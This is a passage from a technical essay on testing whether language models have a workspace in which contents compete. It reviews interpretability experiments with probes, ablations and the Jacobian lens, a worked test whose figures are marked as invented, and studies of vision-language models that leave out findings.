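It is also unclear what counts as losing, because a content may lose only temporarily. After "Ben's city is Oslo", the text might continue "and Anna's is", and attention could return to Lisbon. A temporary loss could still count, because workspace theory also expects people to recover some contents that they missed at first. But the human trace of a faint stimulus lasts for a fraction of a second or so, while the vector at "Lisbon" stays unchanged for as long as the text remains in the model's context. If the model can always retrieve a content, ordinary selection by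 attention may explain why it was not used, and a workspace adds little to the explanation.

The researcher can still make a claim limited to one position in the text, but a stricter test also blocks attention from the later words to the original sentences. The model processes the question about Ben normally, then gets the question about Anna while this block is in place, so any answer has to come from what the intervening positions carried forward. If the model fails, but succeeds once the researcher removes Oslo from those positions, Oslo had been keeping Lisbon from later use as well.

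### Apparent competition

A content can seem to take over even though nothing about it has changed. Suppose the final scores are 9 for "Vienna" and 6 for "Rome", and all other words together carry as much weight as one word with a score of 5. "Rome" has a probability of about 5 percent. If an edit lowers the score of "Vienna" to 3, the probability of "Rome" rises to 71 percent, although its own score is still 6. (These numbers are invented.)

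Measuring the relative preference does not solve this. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, use the margin

M = log P(remembered answer) − log P(answer from the text)

In the example, the margin M rises from −3 to 3 entirely because "Vienna" weakened. M is a good measure of which answer the model prefers, but its rise doesn't show that the model has started to use "Rome".

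Researchers should test for competition in the intermediate layers, because a loss at the last layer comes too late to keep the content out of earlier reasoning. *CoRect* (2026) applied the model's output step to those layers and found cases where the correct answer was strong at first and then lost. It lost in the later layers before the last one in 154 cases, and only at the last layer in 128. But probabilities at an intermediate layer also sum to one, so the correct answer's probability can fall just because another answer's rises. It would be better evidence if removing the rival at that layer let the content affect several later computations.

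Two contents can also be active in the same vector without interfering. If Rome and Vienna lie along perpendicular directions, a later component can read one regardless of the other's strength. The main exception is rescaling. If a vector has only two entries, 3 for Rome and 4 for Vienna, its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives 0.6 and 0.8. Without Vienna, Rome rises to 1. Any other content of the same size would lower Rome by the same amount. In a vector with thousands of entries, one content usually makes up much less of the total length, so the effect should be smaller.

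Some competition affects only one use of a representation. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) examined attention heads, the separate attention operations within a layer, in prompts that contradicted a known fact. The heads that most favoured the fact attended mainly to the contradicting word and lowered that word's score. They could do this without affecting any other use of the word.

### When removing the rival misleads

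To remove a rival content, it is better to edit its pattern than to remove whole components. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that half of the heads that most strongly favoured the text in one kind of conflict favoured memory in another, so a head that seems to carry the winner in one prompt may do something else in the next. Removing several heads does not solve this, because the effects of separate interventions do not always add up (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026).

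Even then, later layers may compensate through self-repair, which *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes as widespread but imperfect and noisy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much self-repair involves no new activity. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the difference in score between the right and wrong verdicts.

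Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in those neurons by degrees. They called its normal value a dose of 1, a value with no information about truth a dose of 0, and the value from the matched opposite statement a dose of −1. For each later neuron or direction, they then measured its contribution E to the verdict at dose λ:

E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ gives the strength and sign of the dependence. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 depended reliably on the dose. In 52 of those 68, γ was negative, meaning that the direction pushed against the main signal more strongly when that signal was stronger.

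Suppose "own" is 1 and γ is −3, which are again invented values. The direction contributes −2 in the normal model, −0.5 at half the dose, and 1 after the signal is gone. These three points lie on a straight line. A researcher who compared only the first and last would see the direction switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and might conclude that a rival had been keeping it out of use. But content kept out by a rival should do little until the rival falls below some level, and then come into use fairly abruptly.

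The straight line predicted the contributions at intermediate doses reasonably well, but Ahmad and colleagues do not claim to rule out other smooth curves. They also tested only one kind of judgement in the four main models, though their practical advice applies more widely. Setting an activation to zero or to its average can correspond to a different dose in every text, sometimes outside the range that normally occurs. They therefore recommend lowering the rival in steps to a level found in real texts.

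Every removal also needs a matched control, in which the researcher removes unrelated content from the same place. This content should be equally strong, and the model should use it for some other answer. If removing it also brings "Rome" into use, the likely cause is rescaling or general disturbance. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the effect they checked.

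### When smooth responses look all-or-none

Workspace theory predicts that a content enters the workspace abruptly, so a sudden switch as the content gets stronger might suggest that it has won. Dehaene and Naccache propose showing a model an image at increasing contrast. Activity should switch on at a threshold in the J-space but rise steadily in earlier layers. They say that this kind of ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" in language models.

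An audit by van Rooyen shows how such a test can go wrong when researchers adapt it from brains to language models. In the original experiment, 20 people heard a vowel in noise at six levels of loudness, including silence, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers reduced each recording to one number per moment and compared two descriptions of the results. In the graded description, the typical response rises smoothly with loudness. In the two-state description, each response is either low or high, and a louder sound makes a high response more likely.

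For a language model, van Rooyen replaced loudness with the number of clues about a concept in a text, from zero to eight, and replaced the brain recording with the output of a linear probe. Since the model is deterministic, any variation between trials has to come from different texts and concepts.

Some concepts need more clues than others, so a chart of responses can have two separate peaks even when no concept responds abruptly. Suppose every response rises smoothly from 0 to 1, but half of the concepts reach the midpoint at two clues and the other half at six. If the response to k clues is 1 / (1 + exp(−(k − m))), where m is the midpoint, then at four clues the first group responds at 0.88 and the second at 0.12. A chart of all the responses at four clues has a peak at each of these values and nothing in between.

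Van Rooyen simulated 12,000 datasets in which every response was graded. The original test, which compared a graded description with a two-state one, was used unchanged and wrongly favoured two states in 989 of them. Where the concepts' thresholds varied most, it did so in 651 of 1,000. The graded description assumed a single threshold for all concepts, so the two-state description fitted data with a mixture of thresholds better. A revised test that allowed for differences between concepts made no such mistake in the 12,000 datasets, and it detected two states in 599 of 600 other datasets that had them.

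The revised test is not ready for real experiments. The graded data came from the kinds of model the test was designed to fit, so it may make more mistakes on other data. Its uncertainty intervals were also too narrow in six of the twelve graded settings. Even so, the original test's errors show that two peaks in pooled data need not mean that any content enters abruptly.

The warning applies to one result about Claude. Gurnee and colleagues blended the vectors for two country names in varying proportions and found that the middle layers switched sharply from one country to the other. Van Rooyen notes that their chart combining many prompts could mislead in the way just described, but that a sharp switch within one prompt could not, so researchers should plot each prompt separately.

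A sharp transition in a single text wouldn't show competition, because one component with a steep response could produce it alone. A better test would also vary the rival's strength. If the two contents compete for entry, the content should need more strength to enter when its rival is stronger.

### A worked test

The following test puts these precautions together. All of its results are invented.

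A researcher chooses 500 landmarks that a 40-layer model can place in the right city from memory. For each one she writes a short text that moves it elsewhere, such as "The Colosseum stands in Vienna. A violinist is playing outside the Colosseum." She then asks the model to do one of four things:

- name the city where the violinist is playing
- name the main language of that city
- choose the right map from a set of city maps
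- find the city's code in a list.

None of these requests mentions the landmark, so the model can't recall its location while reading the request. They also don't repeat the false sentence. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) found that the false answer's score fell markedly when a prompt did not repeat the statement word for word, which suggests that copying had contributed to that score.

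**Choosing the place to edit.** The researcher chooses layer 20, at the last token of the second "Colosseum". The activation there is the same for all four requests because they come afterwards. She blocks attention so that information from the text can reach the requests only through this position, and only from layer 20 onwards. From that layer on, she also blocks attention from this position to the first sentence. The model still gives answers that fit Vienna on 94 to 97 percent of trials for each request, so Vienna is available at this position for all four uses.

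**Presence.** A probe trained on other landmarks picks out the remembered city from 50 candidates on 88 percent of the texts. The same probe scores 3 percent on an untrained copy of the model. The researcher has to measure this in the contradicting texts, because a representation of the remembered city may never have formed there. Paraselli and colleagues found evidence that early attention to a contradicting text can suppress the MLPs, the small networks in each layer that would normally recall the fact.

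To test whether the model uses the Rome pattern, she replaces it with one for Athens. The answers to all four requests stay the same within an equivalence margin of two percentage points. As a positive control, she replaces the Vienna pattern with one for Prague at the same place, and 91 percent of the answers change to fit Prague. This shows that an edit there is early enough to change the answers.

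**Release.** She lowers the Vienna pattern to the level it usually has in texts that mention no city, and leaves the Rome pattern unchanged. She then sorts the answers into those that fit the text, those that fit memory and those that fit neither, much as *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) does. A large rise in answers that fit neither would suggest that she had merely damaged the model.

**Controls.** She removes the equally strong pattern for "violin" instead of the one for Vienna. She also removes Vienna while holding the outputs of the later MLPs at this position at their pre-edit values. Paraselli and colleagues used a similar control to separate the direct effect of blocking attention from its effect through the MLPs. Finally, she replaces Rome with Athens before removing Vienna.

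The table gives two possible sets of results. Each cell lists four percentages, which are the shares of answers that fit Rome when the model names the city, names the language, chooses a map and finds the code, in that order.

| Edit | First set of results | Second set of results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1, 1 |
| Remove "violin" | 2, 3, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 1 |
| Remove Vienna | 74, 69, 71, 66 | 75, 70, 70, 67 |
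| Remove Vienna and hold the later MLPs fixed | 71, 65, 68, 62 | 5, 4, 6, 3 |
| Replace Rome with Athens, then remove Vienna | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 72, 68, 69, 65 |

In the first set, Rome lost to Vienna at this position. Rome was present but unused, and the model put it to all four uses once Vienna was removed. Removing "violin" did not have this effect. Holding the later MLPs fixed made little difference, so the model did not need to recall the city again. When the researcher replaced Rome with Athens, most of the answers that had fitted Rome now fitted Athens, so the pattern the probe had found was the one the model used after Vienna was removed.

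The second set leads to the opposite conclusion, even though removing Vienna had almost the same effect. Rome disappears from the answers when the researcher holds the later MLPs fixed, but remains when the researcher replaces the original Rome pattern with Athens. Removing Vienna must therefore have allowed the model to recall the Colosseum's location afresh. The original Rome pattern played no detectable part, so there is no reason to think it had lost a competition. Removing Vienna would not have been enough to distinguish the two cases.

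If removing Vienna restored only the name "Rome", local suppression would be the likely explanation. If all four answers returned, they might still depend on retrieving that name first.

Even the first set of results doesn't establish a global workspace, because the model might have a separate channel that holds only the current location. To test this, the researcher could remove Vienna and then give the model several unrelated words to keep in mind. If the model then stopped using Rome in all four ways, but Rome still slightly raised the probability of related words such as "Italy", the channel would seem to be general. If the extra words made no difference, the load might have been too small, or Rome and Vienna might have been competing for a channel that holds only cities.

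## What has been found about competing contents in language and vision-language models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes three experiments that carry out parts of such a test. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude several contents at once, using a blend of two countries in the first experiment, a long list of words in the second, and two mental tasks in the third. In each, they used the Jacobian lens to follow which contents stayed readable.

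### A blend of two countries

Researchers can give a transformer an input vector that is partly one country and partly another. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and put this vector in the blank:

e = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

Here e_A and e_B are the vectors for two countries. The model receives country B's vector when α is 0 and country A's when α is 1. Gurnee and colleagues used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, raised α from 0 to 1, and recorded each layer's residual stream at the blank.

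They then measured where each activation h lay on the line between h_B and h_A, the activations that the same sentence produced for the two unmixed countries:

share = (h − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

A share of 0 means the activation matches country B on this measure, and a share of 1 means it matches country A. The measure doesn't depend on the lens.

In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at a threshold. (The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100 whatever the model's real depth, so layer 38 is a little over a third of the way through.) Before layer 38, the lens showed a country only when the input was fairly unambiguous, but by layer 38 it showed one even for the most ambiguous blends.

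For each sentence, Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much α had to change for the share to go from 10 to 90 percent. This width fell steeply between layers 21 and 42. It was slightly smaller, and reached its minimum earlier, for the part of the activation in the J-space than for the rest. Van Rooyen's objection to charts that pool many prompts doesn't apply to this measure, because it is calculated separately for each sentence. The objection does apply to the finding that most activations for the most ambiguous blends were close to one country or the other. The researchers chose a single value of α for each pair of countries, and at that value some sentences may have favoured one country and some the other.

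The abrupt switch is therefore well supported, but it need not come from competition. No ordinary text contains a word halfway between France and Japan, so the early layers may just convert this strange input into the nearest familiar one, without the two words competing. Gurnee and colleagues mention that Janiak and colleagues had already found similar sharp boundaries in middle layers when they moved gradually from one input to another.

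Whenever α makes Japan weaker, it also makes France stronger by the same amount. So if Japan disappears, it may have been too weak to register, or France may have suppressed it. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to vary the two strengths independently.

Little of the losing country seems to survive in the later layers, where both the J-space part of the activation and the rest of it are close to the winner. But about halfway through the model, the J-space part had settled on one country on most trials while much of the rest was still mixed, so the loser may have been present outside the J-space at that depth. Gurnee and colleagues did not train a probe to find it there, or edit the mixed part to see whether later layers used it. Their experiment therefore shows that the model selects one country, but not that the loser was unused or that the winner displaced it.

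### Words that drop out of a list

In another experiment, the model read lists of 80 words separated by commas. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens at each comma and counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 in at least one layer between 38 and 92.

When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any comma, mostly the most recent ones, and this number did not grow as the list went on. In layer 79 alone, only one or two were present at once.

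Lists from one category gave a different result. After the word "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Within the first few items, nearly all 80 words had appeared in one layer or another, including words the model had not yet processed. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the category rather than dozens of separate items.

They then changed the category partway through. When colours followed eight animals, colour words dominated the readout after a single colour. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category appeared in the readout at the start of its block, stayed until the end, and disappeared within a few words of the next block. Words within a block remained readable long after the model had read them, so they disappeared because a new category arrived and not simply because time had passed.

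This looks like a competing content replacing an old one, and it is the clearest such case in these experiments. But the measure is a rank, which can fall even if a word's score stays the same. If 30 colour words rose above "shark", it would drop out of the top 25 even though its pattern was as strong as before.

The readout may also reflect the model's predictions of what comes next. An animal is a likely next word in a list of animals, and a colour is likely once the colours begin. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that next-word predictions sometimes appear in these middle layers. Prediction would explain why the lens shows animals that are not yet in the list, and why the animals vanish when the category changes. It explains the unrelated lists less well, because a word that has just appeared in a random list is not especially likely to appear again.

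The researchers did not probe for the displaced words outside the J-space or test whether the model had stopped using them. In the appendix on the lists, they repeat the measurement in a single layer but don't address either question. The experiment therefore shows that the words were replaced in the readout, but not that they were still present at the comma or that they were unused.

The model could probably still use the animal words in some way. Attention can still read the vector at "shark", and a model that can copy a short list could presumably name the animals again after the colours. To test whether the animal words had lost the competition at the comma, a researcher would have to probe for "shark" there, block attention to the earlier words, and check whether removing the colours restored several uses of the animals.

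### Two tasks at once

Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on two other things. These were citrus fruits and farm animals in one version, and citrus fruits and the sum 3² − 2 in the other. The model wrote only the sentence, so anything else could be detected only with the lens.

Fruits and animals appeared at the same positions. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", for instance, words for both were among the top ranks. Fruits and arithmetic appeared at different positions, with fruits at "ook" and the answer, seven, at "on".

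To measure this, the researchers took the positions where one content was in the top ten and counted how often the other was there too. As a control, they made the same comparison between prompts that each contained only one of the tasks.

| Contents held together | Both present, same prompt | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46 percent | 53 percent |
| A concept and a sum | 9 percent | 29 percent |

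This is better evidence of interference than the word lists. If contents excluded each other only because the top ten has ten places, the two concepts should have excluded each other too. Something about the calculation made sharing a position harder. The calculation may have needed more of the channel, but the model may also have placed the two tasks at different positions. That would have avoided a conflict, so it would not show that either task had lost one.

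Holding a concept appeared to interfere somewhat with the calculation. The answer reached the lens's top five somewhere in the response on 95 percent of trials when the model had only the sum to do, and on 72 percent when it also had to hold a concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe this as a moderate drop in performance, but the model never stated the answer, so the figures measure how often the lens showed it. On trials where the answer didn't reach the top five, the model may not have done the sum, or it may have done it in a form that the lens doesn't read.

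The answer returns more often when the concept is removed, as it might if the two had been competing. But removing the concept also changes the instructions, so the model may instead have devoted more processing to the sum. Gurnee and colleagues did not look for the missing answers with a separate probe or test whether anything used them. For those trials, it therefore remains unknown whether the answer was present, whether it went unused, and whether the concept displaced it.

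A concept can also stay out of the lens readout without a rival, because of how an instruction describes it. In the same copying task, merely mentioning a concept in the prompt usually brought it into the readout. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, but telling it that the concept was irrelevant reduced its presence well below the level from a mention alone.

Another experiment may be a better place to look for a representation that lost a competition. The model read JavaScript with an instruction to imagine that the code was in Python. The lens score for "Python" rose, but a probe for the programming language, with its J-space part removed, hardly moved from its usual reading for JavaScript. The same happened when the model was told to imagine a different verb tense, part of speech or capitalisation. The instruction typically raised the lens score by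 several standard deviations and moved the probe's reading by about one at most, whereas text that really had the imagined property moved the probe's reading by three to six.

This is good evidence that the real language was represented outside the J-space while an imagined one was active inside it. The two are plausible rivals, but the experiment doesn't establish that the imagined language kept the real one from general use. The model might still answer correctly if asked which language the code was actually in. The next step would be to ask that question and others that depend on the real language, and then remove "Python" from the J-space.

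### How the workspace theorists judged the evidence

Anthropic invited three commentaries on these results and published them together in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache wrote one. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, wrote another. The third, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

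Dehaene and Naccache are enthusiastic about the J-space as a counterpart to the workspace, but more cautious about competition. In the first draft of their commentary, they wrote that the J-space results did not establish the all-or-none, competitive entry that workspace theory predicts. After Anthropic's researchers added further analyses, Dehaene and Naccache accepted that ambiguous inputs settle quickly on one possibility and that the findings point to limited capacity. They leave open whether those limits resemble human ones.

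Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues report some competition for access to the J-space but say it is unclear whether this competition resembles ignition in brains.

The capacity also looked too large at first. Gurnee and colleagues estimated it by rebuilding each activation from lens directions, adding them until another one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers this typically took about 25 directions, far more than the few items people can hold in working memory. Dehaene and Naccache reply that several words may describe one object or scene, so 25 words may represent fewer than 25 contents. They suggest that the J-space may hold something closer to a single state of mind. The word lists support this, since a whole family of animals could appear at once but only a few unrelated words could.

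The distinction matters for any test that tries to fill the channel, because twenty words about the sea might take up little more room than one. A researcher who used them to fill it could wrongly conclude that the channel had no limit.

Besides the graded images and double tasks already described, Dehaene and Naccache propose several tests that neuroscientists use with people:

- In the local-global test, a sequence such as AAAAB can be predictable as a whole even though its last item breaks the local pattern. People need to be conscious of the sequence to learn the larger regularity.
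- In trace conditioning, an animal or person has to link two events separated by a gap. Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, suggested a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, with distracting words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the prediction across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.
- In tests of error monitoring, researchers would look for signs in the J-space that the model registers its mistakes and the limits of its knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues have seen "damn" appear there when the model failed to suppress a thought.

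These tests would help show what the J-space is for, but they would not by themselves show that anything had lost a competition. If removing the J-space stops the model from linking "violin" to "river" across a gap, the model needed the J-space for that task, but this could be true without any rival content keeping "violin" out. The word-gap test would provide evidence about competition if the researcher varied what the distracting words loaded into the J-space while keeping the gap the same length.

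### Contents the model could not report

Gurnee and colleagues also placed contents in the model themselves. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added the lens direction for a word such as "lightning" throughout the user's message, and asked what it noticed. The model named the word on most trials. It did not say the word earlier in its reply, so the added direction made the concept available without forcing the model to say the word.

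They then tested whether a concept had to be in the J-space for the model to report it. To get a fuller pattern for each concept, they recorded the activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They divided this pattern into a J-space part, built from 16 lens directions, and the remainder. The J-space part made up only 6 or 7 percent of the pattern's variance. Yet injecting it led to far more reports than injecting the remainder at the same size, and the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

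Swaps gave a similar result. In a naming task, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and named it. In a reasoning task, it had to work out an unstated step, such as identifying a spider before giving the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The table shows how often a swap put the new item among the model's five most likely words in the naming task, and how often it made the matching answer the most likely one in the reasoning task.

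| What the researchers swapped | Naming | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88 percent | 60 percent |
| J-space part of the full pattern | 59 percent | 61 percent |
| Remainder | 5 percent | 28 percent |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space contents held fixed | 0 percent | 6 percent |

The last row suggests that the remainder worked mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space, because the remainder had almost no effect when the researchers prevented this.

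The naming result follows partly from the method, because the lens is designed to find directions that make the model say words. The reasoning result is more informative, since the model never had to say "spider". Together they show how a content can be present, by construction, and yet have almost no influence on naming or reasoning. The later layers barely use the content until something converts it to another form, which explains its weak influence without a rival content.

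A representation can also go unused because it is not copied to where it is needed. Gurnee and colleagues identified the attention heads that best copy J-space contents from one position to another, and switched off the top 1 percent. The model then reported an injected concept 9 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate. On ordinary text, switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads, so general damage is a poor explanation for the drop.

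The injected concept was still present in the user's message, because the researchers kept adding it there, but the model mostly didn't report it. The researchers knew this was because the route to the report was broken. Someone who didn't know that and found the concept with a probe might easily think it had lost a competition. Restoring the heads would restore the reports without changing any rival.

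Gurnee and colleagues compare their results with work by Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey on how models store facts about people and things in a text. Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model stores an entity's name or trait in one format while the text is discussing that entity and in another once the entity is part of the earlier context. When answering an explicit question about this information, the model can access only the format for the current entity.

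In the running example, Anna's city might be in the accessible format until the text turns to Ben, and in the other format afterwards. If so, Anna's city would be a better candidate than the injected concepts for a representation that lost a competition, because a change of subject is an ordinary event and Ben takes the place Anna had held. This would also explain how a probe could find Lisbon at a position where the model could not retrieve it to answer a direct question.

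The finding is evidence that Anna's facts are present and, in a limited sense, unused, since explicit questions are only one way to use a fact. It is weaker evidence that Ben displaced her. The model may reformat her facts because her sentence has ended, whether or not anyone replaces her. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing a text that turns to Ben with one that turns to the weather. Even if Ben did displace Anna, the loss might be limited to later positions, because the vectors at her own sentence were formed while she was the current subject.

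### Correct answers that later layers override

Work on overridden answers began before the Jacobian lens. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Danny Halawi, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt gave language models a series of labelled examples followed by a new case to label. The labels were correct in some prompts and wrong in others. The researchers used the logit lens to see what each model would have answered had it stopped at an intermediate layer.

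In the early layers, the two kinds of prompt led to similar answers. The answers diverged sharply at what the researchers called a critical layer, after which the models given wrong labels became less and less accurate. Part of the cause was a set of attention heads in the late layers that copied wrong labels from the examples. Disabling these heads reduced the loss of accuracy.

This study comes close to the pattern that a claim of displacement requires. The correct answer was readable, the final output did not follow it, and weakening the source of the rival helped restore it. But the researchers measured only one use of the answer, the label the model gave. A late component could override that label without keeping the answer from being used in other ways, so local suppression explains the result at least as well as exclusion from a workspace does. The logit lens also showed only that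 the correct answer was readable, and the researchers did not separately test whether the model represented it.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Francesco Ortu and colleagues, 2024) examined a similar conflict, in which a prompt contradicts a fact stored in the model. As the previous section described, some heads favour the fact by lowering the score of the contradicting word. Strengthening the attention that these heads paid to that word made the model output the stored fact more often. This experiment manipulated the conflict directly, but it again measured which of two words the model outputs. It shows that one answer can suppress another, but not that the suppressed answer was unavailable for reasoning or choice.

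Later results from Dotsinski and colleagues and from Paraselli and colleagues raise the possibility that the contradicting word owes part of its advantage to copying, and that the model never recalled the fact at all. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether the correct label in the 2023 study and the remembered fact in the 2024 study are present in the prompts where they lose.

### Objects that vision-language models leave out

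Vision-language models take images and text as input, so researchers can give them tasks similar to those in studies of inattentional blindness. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models that omit otherwise reportable safety critical signals* (Shin, 2026) made 48 pictures by adding a star or a translucent disc, in several versions, to 12 chest images. Four models either counted the pairs of ribs or described everything they saw, including anything unexpected or artificial. Two other language models judged whether each answer mentioned the added object.

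Shin ran a similar test with 64 written radiology cases. Each contained a lung nodule and a dangerous finding that the instruction did not mention, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models either gave a detailed work-up of the nodule or reported all clinically significant findings.

| Model | Mentioned the star while counting ribs | Mentioned the dangerous finding while assessing the nodule |
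|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 percent | 8 percent |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 percent | 9 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 percent | 53 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 percent | 48 percent |

With the open instruction, the models mentioned the star in 79 to 96 percent of cases and the dangerous finding in almost all of them. Shin defines the gap for each case as

gap = R_open − R_task

where R is 1 if the model reports the finding under that instruction and 0 if it doesn't. Only cases with an R_open of 1 count, so the gap excludes findings that the model cannot report at all. The stimuli had some flaws. Two of the 12 scenes were accidental duplicates, and two of the images were not X-rays. Correcting for these problems left the direction of every comparison unchanged.

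The omissions are large and could matter in a hospital, but they are evidence only about behaviour. A model that answers "12 pairs" has answered the question, and its failure to mention the star needs no further explanation. Shin argues that people also miss the gorilla because they are following an instruction. That is partly right, but viewers who miss it still say they didn't see it when researchers ask them afterwards. Here the model received the open instruction in a separate run, and that instruction practically told it to look for something artificial. A closer comparison would ask the model about the star after it has counted, in the same conversation, while blocking it from looking at the image again.

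The open run shows that the picture contains enough information for the model to report the star, but not that the model represented the star while counting ribs. The model may not have attended to that part of the image, or it may have represented the star fully and left it out of the answer. Shin attributes the omission to how the prompt shapes the report, not to a perceptual bottleneck like the human one, but the two explanations are hard to tell apart without recordings of the activations.

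Shin also found that an independent critic, in a separate open-ended check, recovered every omitted finding in 24 cases. This is a useful safeguard, but the critic could work from the case itself, so its success is weak evidence of what the first model had represented. The study therefore shows that the model omitted findings, but not that it represented them internally, that they went unused beyond the answer itself, or that other content displaced them.

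Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the Jacobian lens to both main parts of such models: an encoder that processes the image, and a decoder that combines the result with the text and writes the answer. In both parts, the lens ranks words from the decoder's vocabulary. For a picture of a bicycle, it might rank "bicycle" near the top in the encoder, before the model has produced any words.

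To apply the lens to images, Huang and Wang gave equal total weight to image tokens, text tokens and formatting tokens. Images produce far more tokens than questions do, so a plain average over the decoder's positions would mostly describe the image. They also subtracted the average activation for a set of ordinary photographs before reading the concepts, because the same uninformative words tended to rank highly for many different images.

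Objects and properties such as colour and material were readable inside the models, and the question changed which of them became more accessible in the decoder. Altering the activations for a concept could change the answers to questions that required several steps of reasoning. The same broad pattern appeared in models of several families and sizes. Concepts became readable fairly early in training, and the models learned later to select reliably among them according to the question.

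This setting is particularly clean because the encoder processes the image before the decoder combines it with the question. A question about the bicycle's shape therefore cannot remove its colour from the encoder. If "red" ranks low just before the answer but the lens finds it in the encoder, the model did represent the colour at the earlier stage.

This is better evidence that the content is present than Shin's experiment provides, and the interventions show that the models can use contents of this kind. But a low rank just before the answer doesn't show that "red" was unused there, or even that it had weakened, since other words may have risen above it. "Red" most likely ranks low because the colour isn't needed to answer a question about the object. Huang and Wang show that the content selected depends on the question, but varying the question cannot distinguish displaced content from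 irrelevant content.

A stronger test would use two objects that are both relevant to the same question. The researcher would find the neglected object in the decoder, replace it to confirm that the answer doesn't depend on it, and then weaken only the other object. Huang and Wang cite earlier work by Fu and colleagues, who found that vision-language models sometimes answer a question wrongly even though the visual information they needed is still readable in their intermediate layers. These cases could be a starting point, because the neglected content is relevant and the wrong answer may help identify the content that competed with it.
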